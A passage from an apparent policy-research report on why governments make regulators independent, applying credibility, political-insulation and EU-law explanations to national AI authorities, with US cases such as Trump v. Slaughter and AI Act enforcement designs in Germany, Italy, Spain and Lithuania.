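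They reasoned that firms that deal with each other mainly through markets get little information from one another about future policy, so they need a regulator they can rely on. Firms that coordinate closely can negotiate many rules themselves and need the regulator less. In economies between these two types, firms are strong enough to demand favours but too divided to agree on common rules. The state often mediates there, and politicians keep more control over regulation.

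The results matched this U-shaped pattern. Predicted independence was 0.74 with the least coordination, 0.36 in the middle and 0.47 with the most. The 0.74 figure depends heavily on the United Kingdom, the only country in the sample with a clearly market-based system. France and Italy had more independent regulators than the pattern predicts for their economies, and Germany had less independent ones. Competition authorities did not follow the pattern either.

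For veto players, Guardiancich and Guidi found a small positive coefficient that was not significant, although they used the same independence scores as Gilardi. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement:

| Study | Sample | Measure of veto players | Coefficient | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi, 2002 | 33 regulators, 7 countries | Database of Political Institutions | −0.34 | Yes, in most models |
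| Gilardi, 2005 | 106 regulators, 17 countries | Average of three datasets | −0.06 | Yes |
| Gilardi, 2007 | 100 regulators, 17 countries | Tsebelis | −0.09 | Yes |
| Elgie and McMenamin | 33 authorities, France | Tsebelis | −0.005 | No |
| Guardiancich and Guidi | 102 regulators, 16 countries | Database of Political Institutions | +0.02 | No |

The coefficients are on different scales, so only their signs and significance can be compared. The dataset by George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed the theory of veto players, counts them for each government. The Database of Political Institutions counts checks on the executive differently and takes less account of whether the governing parties also control parliament. Using this database, Gilardi found a significant relationship in his small first sample, but not when he used it alone in the larger 2005 sample. Guardiancich and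 Guidi did not find one with it either.

Studying more regulators per country would not settle the matter, because regulators in the same country share a political system. A study of 17 countries has only 17 political systems to compare. The difference between sectors is much better established, since each of these studies found more independence in market regulation than in other fields.

These studies explain why governments grant independence, but they don't settle whether it makes promises more believable. Evidence from Latin America and the Caribbean suggests that it can. In *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, Trillas and Montoya studied telecommunications in 23 countries and found that networks reached more people where regulators were independent both in law and in practice. They warn that legal indices alone can misrepresent a country's ability to commit itself.

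### The opposite pattern in central banks

Central banks show the opposite pattern to regulators, although they should be the clearest case of the credibility argument, since economists developed much of it for them. When Gilardi compared the two in the same 17 countries, he found that countries with many veto players had less independent regulators but more independent central banks. Where governments ran a greater risk of losing office to parties with different preferences, regulators were more independent and central banks less so.

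The pattern for central banks comes from the period before the Maastricht Treaty, which made independence a condition of joining the euro. After the treaty, national differences shrank and the relationship disappeared. Gilardi also considered whether the patterns differed because credibility matters more in some fields than in others. If so, regulators of electricity and telecommunications, where credibility matters a lot, should have resembled central banks, but they followed the same pattern as other regulators.

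Philip Keefer and David Stasavage explain that central bank independence may need veto players because a government that can easily take independence away can also threaten to, and a bank that believes the threat will give in. In *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* (2002), they argue that independence solves the credibility problem only under certain political institutions. Gilardi reports that, in their data, more independence went with lower inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances. In a later article, *The limits of delegation*, they add that the effect of veto players depends on who controls the agenda and on whether the veto players have delegated policy to an independent agency.

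Veto players could replace independence in one setting and support it in another, as a change to the invented example shows. Suppose the promise concerns something a minister can change without a vote, such as an interest rate. Coalition partners and second chambers then cannot block a reversal, and the risk is 70% however many of them there are. Now suppose the government hands the decision to a body that will never reverse it. Ministers can still reverse it if they first pass a law to end the body's independence, which every veto player must agree to. With one veto player the risk stays at 70%, because the party that wants the reversal can also change the law. With two it falls to 49%, and with three to 34%.

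On this account, veto players replace independence when the promise is in a statute, and protect it when the promise depends on everyday decisions. This fits central banks well but is not a full explanation. Electricity regulators also make everyday decisions, such as those about prices, yet in Europe they were less independent where there were many veto players. In Latin America, Gilardi notes, countries with many veto players were instead more likely to create independent regulators.

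Gilardi tentatively offers two other explanations. Countries with many veto players, such as Germany, may happen to be those where the public most dislikes inflation, which would explain why their central banks are independent. Or federalism and coalition government may change what politicians gain from controlling monetary policy, for reasons unrelated to credibility. Neither explanation has an obvious counterpart in AI.

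### Who needs a promise about AI

If governments delegate to reassure investors, independent AI oversight should be most common where changing the rules would destroy investments that firms cannot recover. It should be less common where many veto players already protect the law from change. Bodies that only test models should rarely be independent, because they cannot impose costs on anyone.

The last expectation fits the nine national testing institutes, all of which began under ministries. But the premise is doubtful for many enforcement bodies. Most of the eighteen countries host no developer of the most advanced models, so their governments have few such investments to protect. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so a national authority has little to promise their developers. A foreign company that sells access to a model over the internet can leave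 a national market without abandoning a physical network there. Data centres are harder to move, but their owners depend more on electricity supply, planning rules and taxes than on the body that enforces AI safety law.

Firms that adapt AI for closely regulated uses are the most likely to value a national government's promise. A maker of diagnostic software, for instance, may have to pay for tests, documentation and certification before it sells anything, and it would lose that money if the authority changed its interpretation of the rules a year later. Such a firm has reason to want a steady regulator, but less reason than a telephone company, because the sums are smaller and it can often sell the same product in other countries.

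A government might also promise the public that it will enforce the rules when enforcement becomes inconvenient. This promise is closer to the original flood plain example. Suppose a government says it will withdraw unsafe AI systems from hospitals. Once hundreds of hospitals rely on a system, withdrawing it would disrupt care, and the minister may prefer to leave it in place. A developer that expects this has less reason to pay for safety work. If the work costs 10 and a withdrawal would cost the developer 40, it will do the work only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 25%.

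Veto players do little to make that promise credible. They can stop a minister from repealing the law, but the minister can decline to enforce it without their consent. A regulator that the minister cannot instruct could make enforcement more likely, and more veto players would make that regulator's statute harder to change. For a promise of protection, then, independence should increase with the number of veto players, as it did for central banks. A study that found more independent AI authorities in countries with many veto players would contradict the investor version of the theory but not this one.

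Governments have sometimes delegated in order to protect the public. Guardiancich and Guidi recount that after the "mad cow disease" epidemic in the 1990s, the British government created a separate Food Standards Agency to end a conflict of interest. The agriculture ministry had been responsible both for public health and for supporting the farming and food industries. An enterprise ministry that enforces AI rules, as in Hungary, could face a similar conflict.

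Even so, European governments do not seem to respond to this problem often by making regulators strongly independent. In Gilardi's data, regulators of food, medicines and the environment were on average about half as independent as those of electricity and telecommunications. Investors can refuse to build a power station until they trust the rules, but people often cannot refuse to let an employer or a hospital use AI on them, so they have less bargaining power before harm occurs. Much of the EU's AI Act is product safety law, and if governments treat it as they treated food and medicines, their AI authorities will have fairly weak formal independence.

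Making a promise credible also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the government cannot easily change what it promised. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank comparison of five countries, describes this as a tension between committing to stable rules and adapting to changing circumstances. In the flood plain example the right policy is known from the start, but with AI a government may discover two years later that it required the wrong tests. An independent regulator with some discretion could change the tests without waiting for a minister, but firms would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, and a new regulator has no record for them to examine.

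The testing institutes do not fit the idea that governments want to make a credible promise of protection. Their findings could embarrass a minister who has courted the company concerned, and the public cannot easily tell whether a ministry has withheld a finding. Independence would therefore be useful even though the institutes cannot fine anyone. Yet none of the nine governments made its institute independent at the start, not even the British government, which had separated food safety from a ministry for much the same reason.

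## The view that polarised governments protect agencies from their successors

A government may give up control of a policy to reassure people who doubt what it will do later. It may also do so because it distrusts its opponents. If ministers fear losing office to a party that would undo their policy, they can hand the policy to a regulator that the next ministers cannot instruct. Scholars call the risk of such a defeat political uncertainty. Gilardi's European regulators were more independent where governments faced more of this risk, which fits the theory. The theory comes from the United States, which also has the most detailed evidence on it, but the US Supreme Court has recently removed much of the legal protection on which the theory depends.

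### Tying an opponent's hands

The political scientist Terry Moe set out the argument in 1989. Interest groups value a law less if they expect it to be short-lived, so a coalition that may lose the next election has reason to make its policy last. It can write detailed instructions into the statute, give agency heads fixed terms or reserve seats for both parties. *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Strausz, 2017) quotes Moe's description of such delegation as "protective devices for insulating agencies from political enemies".

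Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast reached a similar conclusion in the same year, starting from a different problem. The House, the Senate and the president might all prefer a new policy to the existing one, yet fail to agree on it because each expects the others to shift it in their own favour afterwards. Congress has most reason to fear this from the president, who controls the officials carrying out the policy. Limiting that control can make agreement possible.

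In the 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate US waterways (Lewis 2004, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*). "Transportation should be no political football," he argued. He and like-minded senators worried that a department would change its policy with every administration.

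Suppose a government is choosing between a ministry and an insulated agency, meaning one whose heads the next government cannot instruct or dismiss. Insulation costs the government 2 if it stays in office, because it has given up control. If it loses office, it suffers a loss of d when its opponents run the ministry, but only 1 when the agency is insulated. The more polarised the parties are, the larger d is. If q is the probability of losing office, the government insulates the agency when

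qd > 2(1 − q) + q, so q > 2/(1 + d)

The left side of the first inequality is the expected loss with a ministry, and the right side is the expected loss with an agency. When d is 3, the government chooses an agency only if its chance of losing exceeds 50%. When d is 9, a chance above 20% is enough. Polarisation can therefore lead even a fairly secure government to give up control.

Polarisation also makes the founding statute harder to pass. Opponents who expect to govern soon do not want an agency they cannot direct, and many political systems let them block it. For a government with a 40% chance of losing office, the next table adds an assumed chance that the statute passes.

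| Loss if opponents run the ministry (d) | Government's gain from insulation | Assumed chance that the statute passes | Chance of an insulated agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 | 90% | 0% (the government does not want one) |
| 9 | 2.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 14 | 4.0 | 20% | 20% |

Governments in very polarised countries have the most to gain from protecting an agency from their successors, but they get an independent agency less often than governments in moderately polarised countries. A study could therefore find that polarisation encourages independence if it covers moderately polarised countries, or discourages it if it covers very polarised ones.

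Lewis also points out that insulation works only if the next government cannot easily pass a new law, and the election that brings opponents to power may also give them the votes to repeal the old one. American rules make repeal hard, because most bills need more than a simple majority in the Senate and the president can veto them. In a parliamentary system with two main parties, a new majority can usually change the statute. Insulation is therefore most secure in countries where laws are hardest to pass, but governments there also have the most trouble creating it. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems protect policies in other ways, such as paying out benefits early or organising the people who gain from them.

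### When rivals agree on a regulator

If both parties dislike sudden changes of policy, both may prefer an independent regulator that behaves the same way whoever wins. In a 2002 model of insulation, Rui de Figueiredo assumed that parties dislike such uncertainty. Strausz, studying the regulation of a monopoly, derived the conditions under which they do.

In Strausz's model, each party cares about consumers and about the firm, but they weigh the firm's profits differently:

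party's payoff = consumer surplus + α × profits

The more business-friendly party has a higher α. If the winner of each election sets the regulator's α, the firm's output depends on who wins. Consumers gain less from an extra unit when output is high than they lose from a missing unit when it is low, so fluctuation hurts both parties. Uncertainty can also raise or lower average output, which suits one party and hurts the other. One party may therefore prefer the uncertainty on balance, but the two parties never both prefer it. Strausz shows that if the parties bargain efficiently before the election, they will always agree on a regulator with a fixed α.

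In a simpler invented case, one party wants an AI rule with a strictness of 0 and the other wants 10. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and its ideal. If the winner sets the rule and the odds are even, each party expects to lose 50 (half of 100). A permanent rule of 5 would reduce each party's loss to 25. If the first party has a 90% chance of winning, the parties can still agree on a permanent rule of 1, which reduces the first party's expected loss from 10 to 1 and the second's from 90 to 81. Each gains 9, compared with 25 at even odds.

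Researchers could test this motive for independence against Moe's. As Strausz notes, a government has the strongest reason to insulate its policy when it is certain to lose the next election, but then the parties have no uncertainty to bargain away. A commission that a departing government pushes through alone would fit Moe's account, while one that rivals design together before a close election would fit Strausz's. Strausz's example is the American postal reform of 1970, which created a separate commission to regulate postal rates.

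Antoine Faure-Grimaud and David Martimort had already modelled the insulation motive in 2003, showing that an incumbent can gain from a regulator that its successors do not control. Their 2007 paper, *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator*, adds the danger that the regulated firm bribes the regulator to manipulate information. A regulator who belongs to the governing party leaves office with it, so the firm has to wait until after the election to make a deal, whereas it can make one earlier with an independent regulator, who stays. Independence steadies policy in their model but makes it more expensive to keep the firm from capturing the regulator. They find that the benefit to society still outweighs this cost.

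### How the US Congress designs agencies

Lewis tested the insulation argument in a 2003 book on American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Members of Congress should want more insulation when they disagree with the president, but they can impose it only if enough of them agree with one another. Lewis measured disagreement with the president by divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers, and agreement within Congress by the size of the House majority.

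Many legal scholars came to believe that divided government by itself produces independent agencies. Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, disputed this with data on 68 agencies created in 1887 or later that still existed in 2015. Divided government was statistically significant in only one of their 13 estimates, and only at the 10% level.

Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, replied that Corrigan and Revesz had misread their own results. Their models let the effect of divided government vary with the size of the majorities in Congress, so the coefficient they relied on gives the effect only when the majority parties have no seats. With realistic majorities, their estimates imply a large effect. When Congress opposes the president, raising the Senate majority from 50% to 60% increases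 the chance that a new agency has an insulating feature from about 33% to between 58% and 69%. Lewis also objected that the sample left out most bureaus within departments and every agency that had since closed, so 53 of its 68 agencies were insulated in some way.

But Lewis's revised estimates are less certain than the reply to the critics might suggest. Divided government raised the chance of insulation only when the House majority reached between 57% and 63%, and only about a fifth of the observed cases had majorities that large. For four of the five insulating features, the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. The results were mixed when the two chambers opposed each other.

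The American evidence therefore suggests that disagreement with the president increases demand for insulated agencies, but that Congress creates them only when the president's opponents have large majorities. No party opposed to the president has held 60% of either chamber since the early 1990s. A polarised Congress with narrow majorities would want to insulate agencies from the president but be unable to do so, as in the last row of the table above.

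In the 2004 article, Lewis examined whether insulated agencies last longer. Of 423 agencies created after 1946, 59% had closed or undergone major reorganisation by the end of 1997. The next table converts some of Lewis's coefficients into agency lifetimes, holding the other features constant.

| Feature of the agency | Expected lifetime compared with a similar agency without the feature |
|---|---|
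| Congress created it by statute | 1.6 times as long |
| It bypasses the president's normal budget review | 4.1 times |
| Its heads have fixed terms | 1.5 times (weakly significant) |
| The law limits how many seats one party can hold | 3.2 times |
| A board or commission runs it | 0.5 times |

By these estimates, a commission with fixed terms and party balance would last about two and a half times as long as an agency with a single head and neither protection. A commission with fixed terms but no party balance would last only about three-quarters as long as that agency. A government that wanted an AI commission to survive would therefore have more reason to insist on seats for its opponents than on long terms.

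Lewis believes that insulated agencies last because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants, which changes more slowly than who is president. Lewis assumes this without demonstrating it, because nobody has a measure of policy that covers hundreds of agencies. The results also cover only whether agencies survive, not whether they stay independent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, still exists although the president can now dismiss its members.

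### Party allies at the head of independent regulators

A departing government can leave behind its appointees as well as its rules. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) traced the party ties of about 700 chief executives, deputies and board members appointed to over 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The study counted appointees as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate or worked for one of its politicians.

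In the fifth of cases with the weakest legal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with about 20% in the middle three fifths and 35% in the fifth with the strongest. After allowing for differences between countries, the size and age of the agency and other factors, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the probability of appointing an ally rose from 3% at the lowest level of independence to at least 26% at the highest. Chief executives were more likely than other appointees to be allies. Appointment practices also varied widely between countries, and the Danish and Finnish regulators had no party-linked appointees.

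Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who cannot give a regulator orders try to appoint someone who will do what they want without being told. This weakens the credibility argument, since investors may doubt a regulator whose chairman recently worked for the minister. It is less of a problem for the insulation argument, because a government that expects to lose office may want both an ally in the post and a law that prevents its successors from removing that ally. In an earlier study, Ennser-Jedenastik found that ties to opposition parties made agency executives more likely to lose their jobs, except in agencies with strong legal independence.

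A government may appoint allies to control the regulator now or to influence it after an election, and the data cannot separate these motives. The data also do not show how the appointees behaved. A former party official may regulate independently, and some people keep their party ties private. Still, the findings affect how one should read a new AI authority's statute, because long, protected terms could preserve either expert judgement across elections or one party's influence after voters have rejected it.

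### AI as a party issue in the United States

The insulation argument depends on parties disagreeing, and the American parties did not clearly disagree about AI at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly three-quarters considered the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern.

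The legislators disagreed much more about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and Republicans were over-represented, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

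State laws from the time show the same division. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to open pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection, but only after the bill's supporters dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. In Colorado, a 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote, but a 2022 law restricting facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican support.

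Jacobson and colleagues conclude that cooperation has become harder since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and legislators have moved from general principles to stronger rules. They also point to changes in federal policy, such as the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute. The survey did not ask about independent agencies, but Democrats were much more supportive than Republicans of both formal regulation and more government expertise, and an agency able to penalise companies would need both.

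Some senators have nevertheless proposed independent regulators. In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill for a commission to license and regulate the largest technology platforms. That September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced AI models. Congress enacted neither. Both proposals were bipartisan, which is closer to Strausz's account of a bargain between rivals than to Moe's account of a party protecting itself.

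Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2025 bill on testing advanced AI placed the programme in the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. They may have chosen the department for its laboratories, but an independent commission also offered less protection by then than it had two years earlier, because the Supreme Court had allowed the president's dismissals of several commissioners to take effect while the lawsuits continued.

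Agency independence has also become a party issue. *The Independent Agency Myth* (2023) describes independent agencies as the latest subject of a partisan fight over presidential control, in which Democrats defend them as a way to base decisions on facts and keep politics out. A Republican legislator who accepted the need for AI rules might still object to putting an independent commission in charge of them.

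### What protection is worth after Trump v. Slaughter

The dispute that ended the FTC's independence began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

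The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises that power because it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in federal court. The majority added that officials who are independent of the president often just become more obedient to Congress. Lewis had used the same closeness to Congress to explain why insulated agencies last.

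The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects the members of dozens of similar commissions to have lost their protection too. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling also weakens the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties. A president can dismiss every opponent on a commission and leave their seats empty. In Lewis's data, party balance was associated with much longer agency lifespans than fixed terms were, so the ruling undermines one of the more effective protections.

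The exception for the Federal Reserve is narrow. The Court voted only five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to let Lisa Cook stay on the bank's board while her lawsuit continues (DLA Piper, 2026). The exception also rests on the central bank's distinct history, and a new AI agency would have no comparable history. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and the majority's answer gives little support for extending the exception.

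The invented example can show how unreliable protection changes a government's choice. Suppose the protection fails with probability r, because successors repeal it or a court strikes it down. The government then loses d after all, and it insulates the agency only if

q > 2/[2 + (1 − r)(d − 1)]

When d is 9 and the protection is certain to hold, the government insulates if its chance of losing office exceeds 20%, as before. The threshold rises to 33% if the protection has a 50% chance of failing, and to 71% if it has a 90% chance. If the protection is sure to fail, the government never insulates. This assumes that the founding government respects the agency's independence while it holds office. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will gives up little by signing the statute, but the statute may then be worthless as protection against a successor.

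The Congressional Research Service mentions other ways Congress can limit a president's influence, such as requiring a quorum before a commission can act or more than a simple majority for its decisions. On a five-member AI commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would give the other party a veto. But these rules can only prevent action, so they would protect companies from a hostile president better than they would protect the public from a negligent one. A president who wanted weaker AI oversight could get it by dismissing enough members to stop the commission from deciding anything.

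Congress could instead give a new agency fewer powers. Both Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given existing commissions so much authority without protecting their members from dismissal. Taking that authority back would be difficult, because a president would probably veto the bill and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override it. The difficulty of passing legislation, which was supposed to protect an agency's independence, therefore now helps the president keep control of it.

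These limits apply only to federal agencies. States write many of the country's binding AI rules, and a state legislature could still protect an AI regulator from the governor if the state's constitution allowed it. The Court left open whether Congress may protect federal officials who exercise no executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect a body that only tested models with their developers' consent and published the results, but almost certainly not an agency that could order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

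## The view that governments build on what they have, within EU law and budgets

Many European governments had less choice about independence than the explanations based on credible promises and on political opponents assume. When the AI Act required them to name authorities, they already had regulators for telecommunications, personal data and product safety, each with its own staff, budget and degree of independence. On this view, national politics matters less than which bodies a country already had, what EU law required of them and how much a new one would cost. If so, an AI authority is independent mainly because an older law made it independent for another purpose.

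### How EU countries came to have independent regulators

Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, studied why independent regulators spread across Western Europe, using data on seven fields of regulation in 17 countries from about 1950 to 2002. The outcome measured was the date a country first created an independent regulator in a field, however strong or weak its statute was. The model estimates a hazard, roughly the chance that a country without such a regulator will create one in a given year.

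EU law raised that chance indirectly. No EU law at the time explicitly required an independent regulator, but a 1997 telecommunications directive required governments that still owned or controlled a telephone company to separate its ownership from its regulation. Eight of the fifteen member states still held a majority of their national company's shares in 1999, so the rule affected most governments. The ministry that held the shares could no longer simply regulate the company as well.

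The next table shows some of the predicted chances. They depend on the values chosen for the other variables, so figures from different comparisons can't be compared with each other.

| Comparison | Circumstance | Predicted chance of a new regulator in a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | 1997 directive does not apply | 3% |
| EU law | Countries must put the 1997 directive into national law | 42% |
| Imitation | 10% of possible regulators in similar fields already exist | 3% |
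| Imitation | 50% already exist | 11% |
| Imitation | 90% already exist | 33% |

If the yearly chances stayed constant, a country would have a 9% chance of creating a regulator within three years without the directive and an 80% chance with it. Two other directives, on leased telephone lines and on electricity, had no clear effect of their own.

Gilardi interprets the figures on imitation to mean that independent regulators became the normal choice, whatever they achieved. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the directive, because the measure is only the share of regulators that already existed, which grew over the same years as many other things that might have encouraged governments to delegate. Domestic pressures also remained important. Opening a market to competition made a new regulator more likely where there were few veto players, and so did a high risk of losing office.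 Inheritance adds to the earlier explanations, since some of the regulators countries now have began as responses to those pressures.

Later EU laws were more explicit about independence. Data protection authorities must have complete independence, and the telecommunications code of 2018 bars regulators from taking instructions about their tasks. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had broken the data protection rule by letting state governments supervise the authorities that checked how companies used personal data. The court found that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rule.

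By the time the AI Act arrived, every member state therefore had at least two bodies with some protection from ministers, and many governments turned to them. Austria opened an AI service centre inside its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator before announcing any authority under the Act, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025).

A regulator's protection from ministers' orders does not automatically extend to a new field. A law that stops a minister from giving orders about mobile networks does not clearly cover orders about AI systems, so the national AI law may have to add that protection. A government can therefore choose an independent regulator for AI without making its AI work as independent as its other work.

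Habits can also outlast a change in the law. Portugal's lenders made stronger regulators a condition of its 2011 bailout, and the country passed a general law on regulators' independence two years later. Coroado and Magalhães studied the careers of 152 people appointed to 11 Portuguese regulators over three decades. In *Rules or legacies?*, they found that differences in formal independence had little effect on who ran the regulators. Appointees to financial regulators were disproportionately likely to come from the industry and to return to it. The appointment of people with political links seemed to be more a legacy of state control over a sector. A regulator that takes on AI may keep such habits, even though the state never owned an AI industry.

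### The AI Act's two standards

Article 70's general standard requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it does not mention ministers' instructions, terms of office or dismissal. The Act's preamble lets governments appoint "any kind of public entity" to the job, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows.

Read strictly, Article 70 bars a minister from having the power to order an inspector to drop a case. A more lenient reading is that an authority only has to treat companies fairly and have no stake in the result, which a ministry official can do. Hungary's choice of a minister is hard to defend on any other reading. The lenient reading has some support in older law, because Article 70 repeats a phrase from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, and government inspectorates carry out many of those checks.

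The European Commission's *Article 70* is more precise about resources. It requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, but it sets no minimum budget. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether staff and money are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which may discuss them and recommend changes.

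Other provisions steer governments towards bodies they already have. The default authority for AI in products such as medical devices is the one that already checks those products, and the default for AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services is the financial supervisor. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, attribute this to the Commission's wish to avoid duplicate authorities. A government may choose another body "in appropriate circumstances", which the Act does not define.

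Article 74(8) sets a stricter standard for who oversees high-risk AI systems in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes. A government must assign this oversight to a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The conditions come from a 2016 directive on how police and courts handle personal data. The body's members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and a government may remove them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify. Their terms must last at least four years. The body also needs its own staff and a separate public budget.

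These conditions protect members after they take office more than they limit who gets the job. A government can still appoint political allies, as long as the procedure is transparent. But the ban on instructions rules out a ministry unit, which the lenient reading of Article 70 allows.

The Commission's original proposal would also have let a government assign oversight of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, to an authority that already supervised the police or border agencies. The EU's data protection authorities were concerned about their own limited role, and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, removed the option.

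The stricter standard does not apply to most high-risk uses. A minister can have authority over software that ranks job applicants, but not over software that assesses asylum claims. Article 74(8) also does not specify whether a whole agency must be independent or only the people who decide the sensitive cases. A government that wants to keep control can therefore make a small unit independent and leave the rest of the agency under a ministry.

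### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed only one paragraph of Article 70, about guidance for smaller companies, and left Article 74 unchanged, so both standards of independence remain.

The amendments did change which body supervises some systems. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office's responsibility for systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models has been exclusive in most cases, and it now also covers systems from other companies in the same group. The office also has exclusive powers over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, systems that police or border authorities themselves provide, and systems for the administration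 of justice.

These exceptions do not match the list in Article 74(8). On a plain reading, the national exception for courts does not extend to elections. A company that builds a system for influencing voters on its own general-purpose model now answers to the AI Office, part of the Commission, rather than to an independent national authority. The same applies to a company that builds a policing tool on its own model, although the police force that uses the tool still answers to a national authority. The rule meant to keep sensitive uses away from political control has not been amended, but it no longer covers some large developers in these cases.

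Another change affects countries where a minister supervises AI. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, must now normally request the documents required by the Act through the market surveillance authority. In Hungary that authority is the minister. The minister must answer without undue delay, and the data protection authority keeps any power it has under other laws to ask companies directly. But it now depends on the minister's department for some of the evidence it might use to question that department's decisions.

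The amendments also postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties on AI in regulated products to August 2028. According to the preamble, one reason was that national authorities were set up late. Governments now have longer to prepare before their authorities must enforce the most demanding rules, although the deadline for naming those authorities has long passed.

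### Germany, Italy, Spain and Lithuania under the same law

Of these four countries, only Spain still relies on a draft law for part of its design.

| Country | Lead body and its origin | Political direction over ordinary high-risk uses | Policing, migration, courts and elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, an existing regulator of networks | Answers to a ministry | Independent three-member chamber inside the agency for areas such as policing, migration and the courts |
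| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, created in 2021 | Answers to the prime minister | No separate lead body in the main law; the data protection authority keeps its existing powers |
| Spain | AESIA, created for AI in 2023 | Answers to a ministry | Draft law uses existing independent bodies |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority, an existing regulator | Ministers may not instruct it | The same regulator |

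The German design closely follows the distinction between the AI Act's two standards. The Bundesnetzagentur is the country's sole point of contact for the Commission on AI and leads most enforcement, but German law protects only the chamber from outside instructions. Germany had used a similar arrangement for the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law requires the body that coordinates its enforcement to be completely independent, so Germany placed a protected coordination office inside the same agency. In both cases, lawmakers added independence where EU law required it without making the whole agency independent.

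Spain's draft law of March 2025 would achieve much the same result by dividing supervision among several bodies. The lead agency, AESIA, has its own management, but a secretary of state from the digital ministry chairs its governing council. The data protection agency would supervise biometric systems and border control, the judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and the central electoral board would supervise AI in democratic processes. Spain would not need to make AESIA independent, because these existing bodies would supervise the uses for which Article 74(8) requires independence.

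Italy's choice fits the stricter standard less well. The National Cybersecurity Agency leads enforcement, and the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority. Both are government agencies, and the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of the cybersecurity agency. In a late 2024 opinion on Italy's draft law, the Commission reminded the government that authorities supervising AI in policing, migration, courts and elections must be as independent as data protection authorities. Parliament nevertheless kept both agencies in the final law of September 2025 and added that the data protection authority retained its powers. If the cybersecurity agency supervised these sensitive uses itself, Italy would struggle to show that it met the stricter standard.

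Lithuania went further than EU law clearly required. Its independent communications regulator checks both ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring, and sensitive ones, such as policing. A single regulator is also simpler for companies. But the telecommunications statute that makes the regulator independent might not meet every condition that Article 74(8) sets for AI oversight, such as the narrow grounds for dismissal.

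These cases support the view that governments respond to specific legal duties. Germany and Spain both planned independent oversight for sensitive uses and left a ministry with influence over the rest. The Italian case shows that governments do not always respond, even after the Commission has raised the issue with them.

### Money, staff and time

A government saves money by giving AI oversight to an existing body. Suppose the work needs 40 specialists, and a new body would need another 15 people for accounts, recruitment, legal work and computer systems. An existing body, which already has support staff, would need to hire only the 40 specialists. The saving is the same whether that body is an independent regulator or an agency under a ministry. Cost can therefore explain why governments avoid creating new bodies, but not, by itself, how much independence they choose.

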